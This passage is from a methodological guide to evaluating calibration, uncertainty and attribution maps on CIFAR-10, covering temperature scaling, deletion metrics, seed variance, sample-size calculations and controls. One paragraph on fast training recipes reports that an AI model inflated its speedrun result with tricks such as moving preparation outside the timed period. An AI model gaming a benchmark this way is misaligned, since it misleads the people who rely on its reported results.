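Here $I(f_S;Y)$ is the information the output gives about the class, $\mathrm{CE}(f_S)$ is the calibration error measured in log loss, and $b$ is the same for every $S$. Suppose a cat's ears carry 0.5 units of information, but overconfidence on pictures that show only ears adds 0.3 to the calibration error. Apart from $b$, the ears then get credit for only 0.2.

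The proposed remedy, ReCalX, fits a separate temperature for each of ten ranges of the fraction of pixels altered. The table shows the largest calibration error across all fractions for ImageNet photographs whose altered pixels were set to zero.

| Network | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |

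Fitting a single temperature to ordinary photographs made the Vision Transformer's calibration worse on altered ones, so calibrating in the usual way before computing a map can be counterproductive.

ReCalX also made the explanations more stable under small changes to the image. On a tabular electricity dataset, retraining without the three features that Shapley values ranked highest raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX and 24% without it. The team's earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), reports that the share of a DenseNet's positive Shapley values inside a box around the object rose from 36% to 38%. This small gain measures agreement with people's expectations rather than faithfulness. The retraining test is better evidence, but it used only tabular data.

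Decker and colleagues also prove a limit on how far miscalibration can distort the explanation of one prediction. With 95% probability, the mean squared difference from the explanation of a perfectly calibrated network is at most twice the largest calibration error plus 4.9. This limit is too loose to be useful, because the difference cannot exceed 4 for Shapley values of a probability.

Whether recalibrated maps are better also depends on their purpose. The importance formula measures how much a region helps to predict the true label. Someone who wants to know why an overconfident network gave its answer needs a map that reflects that overconfidence, but ReCalX recalibrates the network's outputs before explaining them.

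### The same decisions, a different score

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ also divides every value in a logit-based Integrated Gradients map by $T$. The pixels keep their order, so a deletion test removes them in the same sequence. A map of the softmax probability behaves differently. Its gradient for pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i} = \frac{p_k}{T}\Bigl(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\Bigr),$$

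and the probabilities $p_j$ inside the brackets change with the temperature. Take the cat photograph with logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for frog and 0 for the other seven classes. Suppose that brightening pixel P lowers only the dog logit, at a rate of 1, while brightening pixel Q lowers each of the seven zero logits at a rate of 2. At $T = 1$, the gradient of the cat probability is 0.154 for P and 0.107 for Q. At $T = 1.5$, it is 0.075 for P and 0.142 for Q. The order reverses because the higher temperature gives more probability to the seven unlikely classes.

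The deletion score can change even if the map doesn't. The next table shows this for two fixed maps, A and B, on a network with only two classes, cat and dog. The "lead" is the cat logit minus the dog logit.

| Pixels removed | 0 | 256 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A: lead | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Map A: probability of "cat", $T = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
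| Map A: probability of "cat", $T = 3$ | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Map B: lead | 8 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Map B: probability of "cat", $T = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Map B: probability of "cat", $T = 3$ | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The network predicts "cat" at every step and at both temperatures, yet map B scores better (lower) at $T = 1$ and map A scores better at $T = 3$. Map A removes most of the evidence in the first step, but at $T = 1$ the probability is so close to 1 that it barely falls. Dividing by the starting value doesn't change the ranking, because both curves start at the same point.

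This matters for one of the main results in *Calibrate to Interpret*. Scafarto and colleagues varied the temperature of two CIFAR-100 networks and found that Meaningful Perturbation had its lowest deletion area where the network was calibrated. But arithmetic alone can produce a minimum at a middle temperature. Map A never changes, yet its area divided by its starting probability is 0.83 at $T = 1$, 0.71 at $T = 3$ and 0.81 at $T = 10$. Although it is suggestive that the minimum fell at the calibrated temperature for both networks, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better maps from that of a change in scale. Scafarto and colleagues also checked that random maps had similar curves before and after calibration, but a random map removes evidence more gradually than a good one, so its curve may respond differently to temperature.

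The missing control is to score the old and new maps on the same network at the same temperature. Another option is to record the lead instead of the probability, because changing the temperature then rescales every curve equally. By that measure, map A scores best at every temperature. Accuracy, which ROAD uses, doesn't depend on the temperature.

### Agreement from image to image

A deletion score averaged over a test set doesn't show whether the method with the best average is also best on most individual images. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using a CIFAR-10 network with 86% accuracy. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, removing up to 100 pixels from each of the 10,000 test images. For each image, they ranked the methods by how much the removal lowered the network's confidence.

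They measured agreement between the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing that treats each image as a judge:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, so alpha is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. Suppose three methods rank 1, 2, 3 on one image and 1, 3, 2 on another. The squared differences between the ranks are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. Two ranks drawn at random from the six have an average squared difference of 1.6, so alpha is $1 - 0.67/1.6 = 0.58$. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

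The table gives alpha on CIFAR-10 after 100 pixels.

| Removal order | Fill | With edge detector | Without edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF | Average colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| MoRF | Random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| LeRF | Average colour | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| LeRF | Random colours | 0.28 | 0.28 |

All the values are low, and the highest is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked near the bottom on many images. With thousands of images, alpha is approximately the average rank correlation between two images' rankings. An alpha of 0.13 therefore means that the best method on one image is a poor predictor of the best method on another.

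Averages are much more stable. Even with an alpha of 0.13, the average rankings from two separate sets of 100 images would have a correlation of about 0.94, by the standard formula for the reliability of averages. So when alpha is low, methods can still be compared by their average scores, but a good average score is not a reason to trust a particular map.

But averaging can't remove a bias that affects every image. The edge detector did badly in the MoRF order but was among the best in the LeRF order. Saturated confidence also affected these results. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the test images. Two methods that mark evidence against the predicted class, SHAP and gradient times input, did worse than random removal in the LeRF order, but better than random on the 1,600 images with confidence of at most 0.8. LeRF first removes the evidence against the class, which should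 raise the probability, but a probability of 0.99 can barely rise.

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, used alpha to test whether different training makes the rankings more consistent. Their changes included training the network on altered images, so that removed pixels would be less unfamiliar to it, and using a loss that discourages overconfidence. They report significant improvements in reliability across metrics, datasets and attribution methods. But the result applies to the specially trained network, whose maps may differ from those of the network someone originally wanted to explain.

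### How certain is a map?

Training a network again from another seed changes its maps as well as its predictions. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, use this variation to measure how certain an explanation is. Their procedure on CIFAR-10 has four steps:

1. Train a small convolutional network with a method that gives several predictions per image, such as a deep ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout.
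2. Compute a separate attribution map for each prediction.
3. For each pixel, calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its values across the maps.
4. Divide them to get the coefficient of variation, $\sigma/\mu$, and display it as another map.

If five networks give one pixel the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.14. Another pixel gets 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.0. Its standard deviation is only slightly larger (0.17), but its mean is 0.02, so its coefficient is 8.6. For maps with positive and negative values, a high coefficient may therefore just mean that the pixel hardly matters.

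Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro conclude from example heatmaps that Guided Backpropagation has lower uncertainty than Integrated Gradients. They also ran deletion and insertion tests that ordered the pixels by either the mean map or the standard deviation map. Their deep ensemble's results, averaged over the ten classes, were as follows.

| Map that sets the order | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
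|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation, mean | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Guided Backpropagation, standard deviation | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The mean map and the standard deviation map of Guided Backpropagation score almost the same. Pixels with large attributions probably also vary the most, in which case the standard deviation map adds little to the mean map.

According to the paper, frogs have the best explanations and dogs the worst. For the mean map of Guided Backpropagation, frogs have a better insertion score than dogs (0.86 against 0.30) but a worse deletion score (0.65 against 0.41). Both scores rise when the network gives a class high probabilities throughout, so the difference may reflect the network's confidence in frogs more than the quality of the maps.

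Low variation is ambiguous. An edge detector produces the same map for every network, so its coefficient of variation is zero, but it explains nothing about any of them. Guided Backpropagation resembled an edge detector in the original randomisation tests, where its maps persisted after every weight was scrambled. If it behaves the same way here, the five maps agree because they all show the same photograph. A tester can check this by adding untrained networks with the same architecture. If the trained networks' maps resemble each other much more than they resemble the untrained networks' maps, the agreement reflects something the networks learned.

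Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, adapted the randomisation tests to this setting. The standard deviation of the maps should rise as more layers are scrambled, and it should be higher for a network trained on random labels. On CIFAR-10 they tested only Monte Carlo dropout, and they used SSIM to compare the standard deviation map with the original rather than checking whether the standard deviation rose. Both attribution methods passed.

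SSIM shows that a map has changed, but not whether its values rose or fell. In the paper's example, the standard deviation map for Integrated Gradients became almost blank as the weights were scrambled, although the standard deviation was expected to rise. Completeness likely explains this, since a scrambled network may give nearly the same output for the image and the baseline. The attributions then shrink, and so does their standard deviation. After training on random labels, the standard deviation map for Integrated Gradients still had an SSIM of 0.89 with the original, so it had changed little.

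The result for Guided Backpropagation was more favourable. The SSIM of its mean map fell to about 0.1 after scrambling, so on this network its maps were not just copies of the image's edges. However, the maps also became noisier, and random speckle can lower SSIM too.

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye compared the standard deviations directly on a table of house prices. Ensembles passed all four tests, two with Guided Backpropagation and two with LIME. Monte Carlo dropout passed two, and DropConnect, which switches off weights instead of units, passed none. This makes ensembles the best candidates for CIFAR-10, where the tests have not yet included them.

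A network's uncertainty might also predict when its explanation map is unstable. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adding noise to leaf photographs raised epistemic uncertainty and lowered the SSIM between maps, with a rank correlation of −1.0 across noise levels. Because noise affects both quantities, this correlation shows only that uncertainty rose and SSIM fell with each increase in noise. A stricter test would hold the noise level fixed and check whether images with higher uncertainty have less stable maps.

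### Maps that explain the doubt

An uncertainty attribution scores each pixel by its contribution to the network's uncertainty rather than to a class. If a blurred muzzle makes it unclear whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, an ordinary attribution map might mark the whole head, while an uncertainty map should mark the muzzle. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most earlier methods used small images from MNIST and CIFAR.

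One approach, which Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, evaluate, uses the same numbers as Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's pipeline. It computes a map for each network in an ensemble and takes the variance of each pixel's values, but it treats this variance as an explanation of the prediction's uncertainty rather than as the uncertainty of the explanation. The justification is that if each network's attributions $e_i$ add up to its output, then

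$$\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\sum_i e_i\Bigr) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(e_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j).$$

The uncertainty map keeps only the first sum. Suppose one network gives two pixels values of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Both outputs are 0.7, so the prediction has no variance, but the map still gives each pixel 0.0625 because it leaves out the negative covariance that cancels the pixel variances. Schiller and colleagues add that the justification fails for LIME and for versions of SHAP that use random sampling, since part of the variance then comes from the sampling.

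*Getting a CLUE* (2020) introduced CLUE, a method that shows what would have to change in an image to make the network's prediction less uncertain. It uses a generative model, which compresses an image into a short code and turns codes back into images. CLUE starts from the code of an image with an uncertain prediction and searches for a code whose image looks similar but gives a less uncertain prediction. The differences between the two images are the explanation. The generative model keeps the search among realistic images, whereas a direct search over pixels could reduce the uncertainty through changes nobody can see.

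In a user study in the same paper, people predicted a model's behaviour better after seeing such explanations. However, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) shows that one image can have many explanations. An unclear animal might be changed into a clear cat or a clear dog, so a single explanation shows only one way to resolve the uncertainty.

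Schiller and colleagues tested variance-based maps with eight metrics on tabular wine data and on MNIST digits. They combined Monte Carlo dropout or DropConnect with several attribution methods and scored 100 examples in each of five training splits. The wine data also helped check the metrics, since LIME and sampled SHAP should do badly on it. When they recomputed each map with new random seeds, the rank correlation was at most 0.13 for these two methods and at least 0.96 for the others, so this metric detected the problem. A deletion test that tracks uncertainty barely detected it, with scores of 1.21 and 1.22 for the two methods against about 1.12 for the others under dropout. A metric for stability under small input changes even ranked SHAP first.

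The framework's best-known finding is low agreement between methods. For each metric, Schiller and colleagues correlated two methods' scores across examples. Most of the average correlations were below 0.5, and for the deletion test on MNIST the average was 0.04, so different methods tend to score well on different examples. These correlations don't measure whether the maps themselves agree or whether the ranking of the methods is stable. Schiller and colleagues measured the ranking's stability separately, and for the deletion test it was 0.85 on the wine data but only 0.26 on MNIST.

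Two other results better support their conclusion that no single metric is enough. Two of their metrics are meant to test whether added uncertainty is attributed to the right features, but the scores from these two were almost uncorrelated. One of them inverts the colours of 25 patches in an MNIST image and checks whether those patches rise in the uncertainty ranking. The patches fell on average with every method. The experiment can't distinguish whether all the maps are wrong or inverting patches is a poor way to add uncertainty.

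On CIFAR-10, a tester could instead create uncertainty with a known cause. In the earlier patch experiment, the patch could be red on training images labelled "cat" and blue on those labelled "dog", so that the networks learn to rely on its colour. A purple patch on a test image should then make the ensemble uncertain, and a good uncertainty map should mark the patch much more strongly when it is purple than when it is red or blue. The tester has to check the predictions before reading the map. If every network gives the purple image a probability near 0.5 of being a cat, the networks agree, and a map based on their variance may miss the patch even though it causes all the uncertainty.

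## Designing and running the comparison

A new method may beat an old one on the CIFAR-10 test set because it is better, because its network happened to suit those 10,000 images, or because it used five times as much computation. Repeated runs show how much of the difference could be due to luck, and controls test other explanations, such as the extra computation.

### Luck with images and luck with seeds

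A network's accuracy on 10,000 test images is an estimate of its true accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. If the true accuracy is 95%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/10{,}000}$, or 0.22 percentage points, so the measured accuracy usually falls within 0.4 points of the true one. The random seed adds more noise because it sets the starting weights and the order of the training images.

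Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured the seed's effect by training a nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times in each of several settings. After 64 epochs on CIFAR-10, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst networks were 1.4 points apart.

Jordan then split the test set in half to see whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

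This happens because the networks' mistakes are almost independent. Among the 60,000 networks, 36.2% were right about one test image and 60.7% about another. If the two outcomes are unrelated, 22.0% of networks should be right about both, and the actual share was 21.8%. Training a network is therefore much like tossing a separate weighted coin for each image. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of runs get image $i$ wrong, the coin tosses alone give test accuracy a standard deviation of

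$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)},$$

which is 0.145 points here. The actual figure was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimates that true accuracy, on an endless supply of images, varies by only 0.033 points between runs.

Jordan's figures imply three separate contributions to the noise in one network's measured accuracy.

| Source of noise | Standard deviation | What reduces it |
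|---|---|---|
| How hard the sampled test images are | 0.18 points | More images |
| Which borderline images a run happens to get right | 0.145 points | More images or more runs |
| Real differences in quality between runs | 0.033 points | More runs |

Averaging 100 runs narrows the 95% interval for true accuracy only from about ±0.45 to ±0.35 points, because every run uses the same test images. A comparison between two methods can be more precise. Both methods are tested on the same images and mostly have difficulty with the same ones, so much of the remaining 0.18-point standard error cancels when we subtract one accuracy from the other.

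Reporting only the best of several runs raises the published accuracy without improving the network. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and found a gap of 1.82 points between the best and worst seeds. Picard warns that researchers may search for lucky seeds without meaning to, since every small change to a method also changes the random variation in its result. If results have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the best of ten equally good variants will beat their average by about 0.23 points.

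Picard also concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan's split test contradicts this for fully trained networks, but after only four passes through the training images, true accuracy varied by 0.52 points between runs. It also varied more when the test images differed from the training images. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 on sketches. Seeds may therefore make a real difference on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, so a test on those images needs its own estimate of the spread between runs.

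### Metrics other than accuracy

Networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely on another measure. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits and used a program to try to prove, for each image, that no change below a given size could alter the label. The share of images with such a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds. Accuracy varied by only 0.057 points, but they stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% on the test set, which forces the accuracies to be similar.

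In this case, seeds that did well on one half of the images also tended to do well on the other half. The correlation between the networks' results on the two halves was at least 0.966 for images of digits and at least 0.311 for photographs of Mars. We therefore can't assume that Jordan's reassuring result about accuracy holds for other metrics.

Scores for individual images can be noisier than averages over many images. *Measured or Real?* (2026) trained eight ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and scored each training image's difficulty by the size of the network's prediction error early in training. With one network, seed noise made up 45% of the variance in these scores. Averaging over five networks would reduce that share to about 14%. In *MVC-Bench* (2026), a study of medical images, the spread of ECE between seeds depended strongly on the architecture, so an estimate of this spread from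 one architecture may be wrong for another.

Equally accurate networks can also give different attribution maps, even when they predict the same class. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, after training pools of 100 networks on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, varying the starting weights, the order of the data or the dropout pattern. The number of near-best networks in a pool didn't reliably predict how much their maps differed.

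The ranking of attribution methods may be more stable than the maps. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.85 between LIME maps from ten seeds of the same architecture. *CASE* (2025) ranked methods by how much their maps change with the class they explain, and the order stayed the same across five networks trained on CIFAR-100. Five runs can support a ranking if a pilot shows large gaps between the methods.

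### How many runs

In an example from *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024), a small change to training raises accuracy by 0.02 points. With a spread of 0.14 points between runs, Jordan calculates that confirming the gain takes 133 runs. At that number, $1.645 \times 0.14/\sqrt{n}$ equals 0.02, where 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The calculation assumes that the old method's average is already known exactly. It also places the expected result right on the cut-off, so the experiment would miss a real gain of 0.02 points about half the time. A study that trains both versions and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain needs

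$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.645+0.842)^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the spread between runs, $\delta$ is the gain and 0.842 is the value that corresponds to an 80% chance. For Jordan's example, $n$ is 606. The table gives the cost for several gains, with both versions included. The runs of 3.29 seconds use Jordan's fast recipe, and the five-minute runs use a standard ResNet-18.

| Gain in accuracy | Runs of each version | At 3.29 seconds per run | At 5 minutes per run |
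|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 606 | 66 minutes | 101 hours |
| 0.05 points | 97 | 11 minutes | 16 hours |
| 0.10 points | 25 | 3 minutes | 4 hours |
| 0.20 points | 7 | 46 seconds | 70 minutes |

The formula slightly understates the smallest number, because seven runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

A gain of 0.02 percentage points is two images out of 10,000. Even with 606 runs of each version, a researcher can't show that the gain would appear on different images. Suppose the difference between the two versions' chances of labelling an image correctly has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across images. The choice of 10,000 images then adds noise of 0.05 points to the comparison, more than twice the gain, however many networks the researcher trains.

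*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to account for both kinds of luck. A program draws runs at random with replacement, does the same with the test examples, and recomputes the difference between the methods. Repeating this a thousand times or more shows how much the difference could vary. If both methods start from the same trained network, the program draws matching runs for each. Otherwise it draws the runs separately but still uses the same test examples for both methods.

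Ignoring the variation between runs or between examples can make a result look too certain. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in a language model, with 25 runs of each. Resampling only the runs gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the examples gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, which is not significant.

Their proof covers metrics that are averages over examples, such as accuracy and log loss, and they expect the method to work for AUROC and ECE too. However, resampled ECE values tend to be too high, because a resampled test set contains repeated images, which increase the chance error in each bin.

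### Fast recipes and their side effects

Jordan's times are for an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training takes 10.4 seconds to reach 95% accuracy and 46.3 seconds to reach 96%. A consumer card is also fast enough. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) reports 3.68 seconds per run for a version of the 94% recipe on an RTX 4090.

AI models now help to write these recipes. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 cut the record time for reaching 94% accuracy on an A100 from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, mainly by starting training on shrunken images. The improvement first measured about 22%, but part of that came from tricks such as moving preparation outside the timed period. The real gain was 7.6%, which the testers confirmed over 200 runs.

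Ten runs are too few for some decisions in such searches. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents rejected a recipe that averaged 95.956% accuracy because the target was 96%. They then changed one setting, reached 96.008% in 25.1 seconds and accepted the result. If accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.12 points between runs, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.05 points, so the 0.052-point gain may be luck.

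Fast training recipes can also distort what an uncertainty test measures. Jordan's 94% recipe averages the network's predictions over six shifted and mirrored copies of each test image. Over 10,000 runs, this averaging raised accuracy from 93.25% to 94.01% and reduced the spread between runs from 0.157 to 0.128 points, but it raised a measure of calibration error from 0.031 to 0.053. An attribution map for the original image alone would explain only part of the averaged prediction.

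The recipe also uses label smoothing, which sets the training target at 0.82 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of the others. If a network met these targets exactly, its confidence would be far below its accuracy. A researcher testing confidence or maps should switch off both features, retune the recipe, and measure its accuracy and spread again.

### Controls

Extra runs make an average more precise, but they don't show what caused a difference. Each control in the table tests a simpler explanation for a good score.

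| Control | Simpler explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random map | Any order of removing pixels would score as well |
| Edge map | The map shows the photograph, not what the network computes |
| Untrained network | The result doesn't depend on anything the network learned |
| Temperature scaling | Adjusting one number would improve confidence as much |
| Single network with an ensemble's compute | The gain comes from extra computation |

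A random map should be about as patchy as the real one. The untrained control should include more than one network. Jordan's untrained networks averaged 10% accuracy, as expected from guessing, but individual networks ranged from 6% to 14%.

The compute control matters because ensembles usually predict better than their members. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), an ensemble reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while its members averaged 83%. An accuracy gain that large improves log loss and AUGRC by itself.

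### What controls revealed about generative paths

Integrated Gradients usually follows a straight path from a black image to the photograph. Several recent methods instead run a generative model backwards to turn the photograph into noise, then add up gradients along the model's curved path back to the photograph. These methods score much better than the standard method with a black baseline, and their developers attribute the improvement to the realistic path.

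The comparison changes two things at once, the baseline and the path. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separated them with three controls:

- **A straight path.** They kept the noise image that the model produced for each photograph but joined the two with a straight line.
- **Shuffled baselines.** They used straight lines again but gave each photograph the noise image that belonged to another.
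- **Plain random noise.** They dropped the generative model and drew the baseline from a random number generator.

The study covered two kinds of generative model and nine metrics, using ImageNet, pet and flower photographs, with two classifiers for each dataset. The table shows how often each change improved the score, made no clear difference or worsened it, out of 48 tests per cell.

| Change | Diffusion model | Flow-matching model |
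|---|---|---|
| Curved path to straight path | 33 / 12 / 3 | 10 / 25 / 13 |
| Own baseline to shuffled baseline | 17 / 28 / 3 | 16 / 28 / 4 |
| Full generative method to plain noise | 40 / 8 / 0 | 23 / 20 / 5 |

The original comparison was misleading because it made the generative model look very effective, when a straight path from plain noise did slightly better. The average deletion area, where lower is better, was 0.127 for the path from noise, 0.136 for the better generative method and 0.264 for the black baseline.

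Averaging the maps from sixteen noise baselines lowered the area further, to 0.090. This takes sixteen times as many gradient calculations, so Kavak and Wachinger also averaged sixteen irregular paths from one noise baseline, which gave 0.099. They correctly conclude that varying the baseline works better than varying the path, but varying only the path produced about three quarters of the improvement from 0.127 to 0.090.

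The study also shows why relying on a single metric is risky. Guided Backpropagation put its highest-scoring pixel on the object in 84% of images, but its maps for two different classes had an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. The maps therefore revealed almost nothing about why the network chose one class over the other.

Kavak and Wachinger filled removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, which makes the deletion scores less trustworthy. They also trained only one network per setting, and their significance tests accounted only for differences between images, so retraining the classifier might change some of the close results. Neither problem is a reason to favour generative paths, because the evidence for those paths came from similar tests with fewer controls.

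### A full plan for one question

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an ensemble of five networks improves both uncertainty and attribution maps on CIFAR-10. "Improves" needs a comparison, and the fairest one is a single larger network with the same training compute. The researcher therefore writes down two narrower claims before training anything:

1. When the classifiers decline their least confident images, the ensemble lets fewer mistakes through. The primary metric is AUGRC.
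2. The ensemble's maps are more faithful to the ensemble than the larger network's maps are to that network. The primary metric is the ROAD gap: accuracy after removing the 10% least relevant pixels, minus accuracy after removing the 10% most relevant.

The researcher also has to set the smallest gain that matters for each claim. For AUGRC, it could be 5 fewer accepted mistakes per 10,000 images, averaged over thresholds. A network with 94% accuracy and an error AUROC of 0.92 accepts an average of about 63 such mistakes, so this would be an 8% reduction. For the ROAD gap, the smallest gain could be 2 percentage points. These are judgements about usefulness, so the researcher has to make them before seeing the results.

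**Training.** The researcher sets aside 5,000 training images and trains 100 small networks on the other 45,000. The researcher then groups the networks into 20 ensembles of five, using each network only once. Reusing networks would produce many more ensembles, but their results would not be independent because they would share members. Each ensemble counts as one repeat, so the study has 20 repeats, not 100.

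By Jordan's figures, five runs of the 94% recipe take $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. One run of the 95% recipe, which uses a wider network, takes $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations over 15 passes through the data, so extending it to 19 passes makes the compute about equal. Training 20 of these wider networks and the 100 small ones should take about ten minutes on an A100.

The researcher fits a separate temperature for each ensemble and each larger network, using the 5,000 held-out images. That should be plenty, because Tao and colleagues found that the ECE of temperature scaling hardly changed with the number of fitting images. The researcher makes all other choices on held-out images too, using a few pilot networks with separate seeds. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026), a study of a different training method on CIFAR-10, follows the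 same rule and never pools development seeds with the final runs.

**Maps.** Both arms use Integrated Gradients on the logit of the predicted class, with straight paths from random noise. The ensemble averages one map from each of its five networks, and the larger network averages five maps from different noise baselines. If only the ensemble's maps were averaged, it might win only because averaging makes maps smoother. The researcher also runs ROAD with random maps and edge maps on both arms. If the edge map's gap is larger on the ensemble too, the ensemble may simply react more strongly when outlines disappear. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the baseline, the path, what counts as a missing feature and other such choices with the results.

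**Testing.** The final test uses ciFAIR-10, so that memorised near-copies don't count. A program then compares the arms:

1. Draw 20 ensembles with replacement, and separately 20 larger networks.
2. Draw 10,000 test images with replacement, and use the same ones for both arms.
3. Compute the average difference between the arms on each primary metric.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the middle 97.5% of the differences as the interval for each metric.

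The intervals are 97.5% rather than the usual 95% because either of the two claims could succeed by luck. This keeps the chance of at least one false success to at most about 5%. The correction would be unnecessary if the researcher planned to announce a result only when both claims succeeded. Secondary results, such as log loss or performance on corrupted images, need their own correction. Holm's method, which Kavak and Wachinger used, compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops when a p-value exceeds its threshold.

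The pilot shows whether 20 ensembles are enough. The comparison has an 80% chance of detecting the smallest gain that matters only if the standard error is at most 1.6 mistakes per 10,000 images for AUGRC and 0.65 points for the ROAD gap. If the standard error is larger, the researcher can train more ensembles when the noise comes mainly from the runs, but only a larger test set will help when it comes mainly from the images.

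**Reading the results.** The researcher also fixes the verdicts in advance.

| Interval for the gain | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely above the smallest gain that matters | Useful improvement |
| Above zero, and includes the smallest gain that matters | Improvement, perhaps too small to be useful |
| Entirely below the smallest gain that matters | No useful improvement |
| Includes both zero and the smallest gain that matters | Undecided |

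Suppose the ensemble lets through 12 fewer mistakes per 10,000 images (interval 8 to 16) and its ROAD gap is 0.4 points larger (interval −0.7 to 1.5). The ensemble then usefully improves selective prediction but not the maps. Averaging the two results into one score would hide this difference.

Higher accuracy alone could explain the ensemble's better AUGRC. If the larger network is 94% accurate, the ensemble is 95% accurate, and both have an error AUROC of 0.92, the number of accepted mistakes per 10,000 falls from 63 with the network to about 50 with the ensemble. The researcher should then credit the gain to better predictions.

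The last step is to repeat the study on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size, with the same metrics, thresholds and verdicts. Jordan's 96% recipe is the safer choice because it reached 79.8% on CIFAR-100 without retuning, against 78.0% for a standard ResNet-18. Part of that lead comes from averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image, which the ResNet-18 didn't do. At 46 seconds per run, 100 networks take about 77 minutes, and the larger networks should take about as long.

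If a claim holds on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, the researcher should report it as a result about CIFAR-10. If it holds on both, it probably holds for other small photographs from similar sources. Claims about large photographs need a separate test, because uncertainty methods often rank differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.
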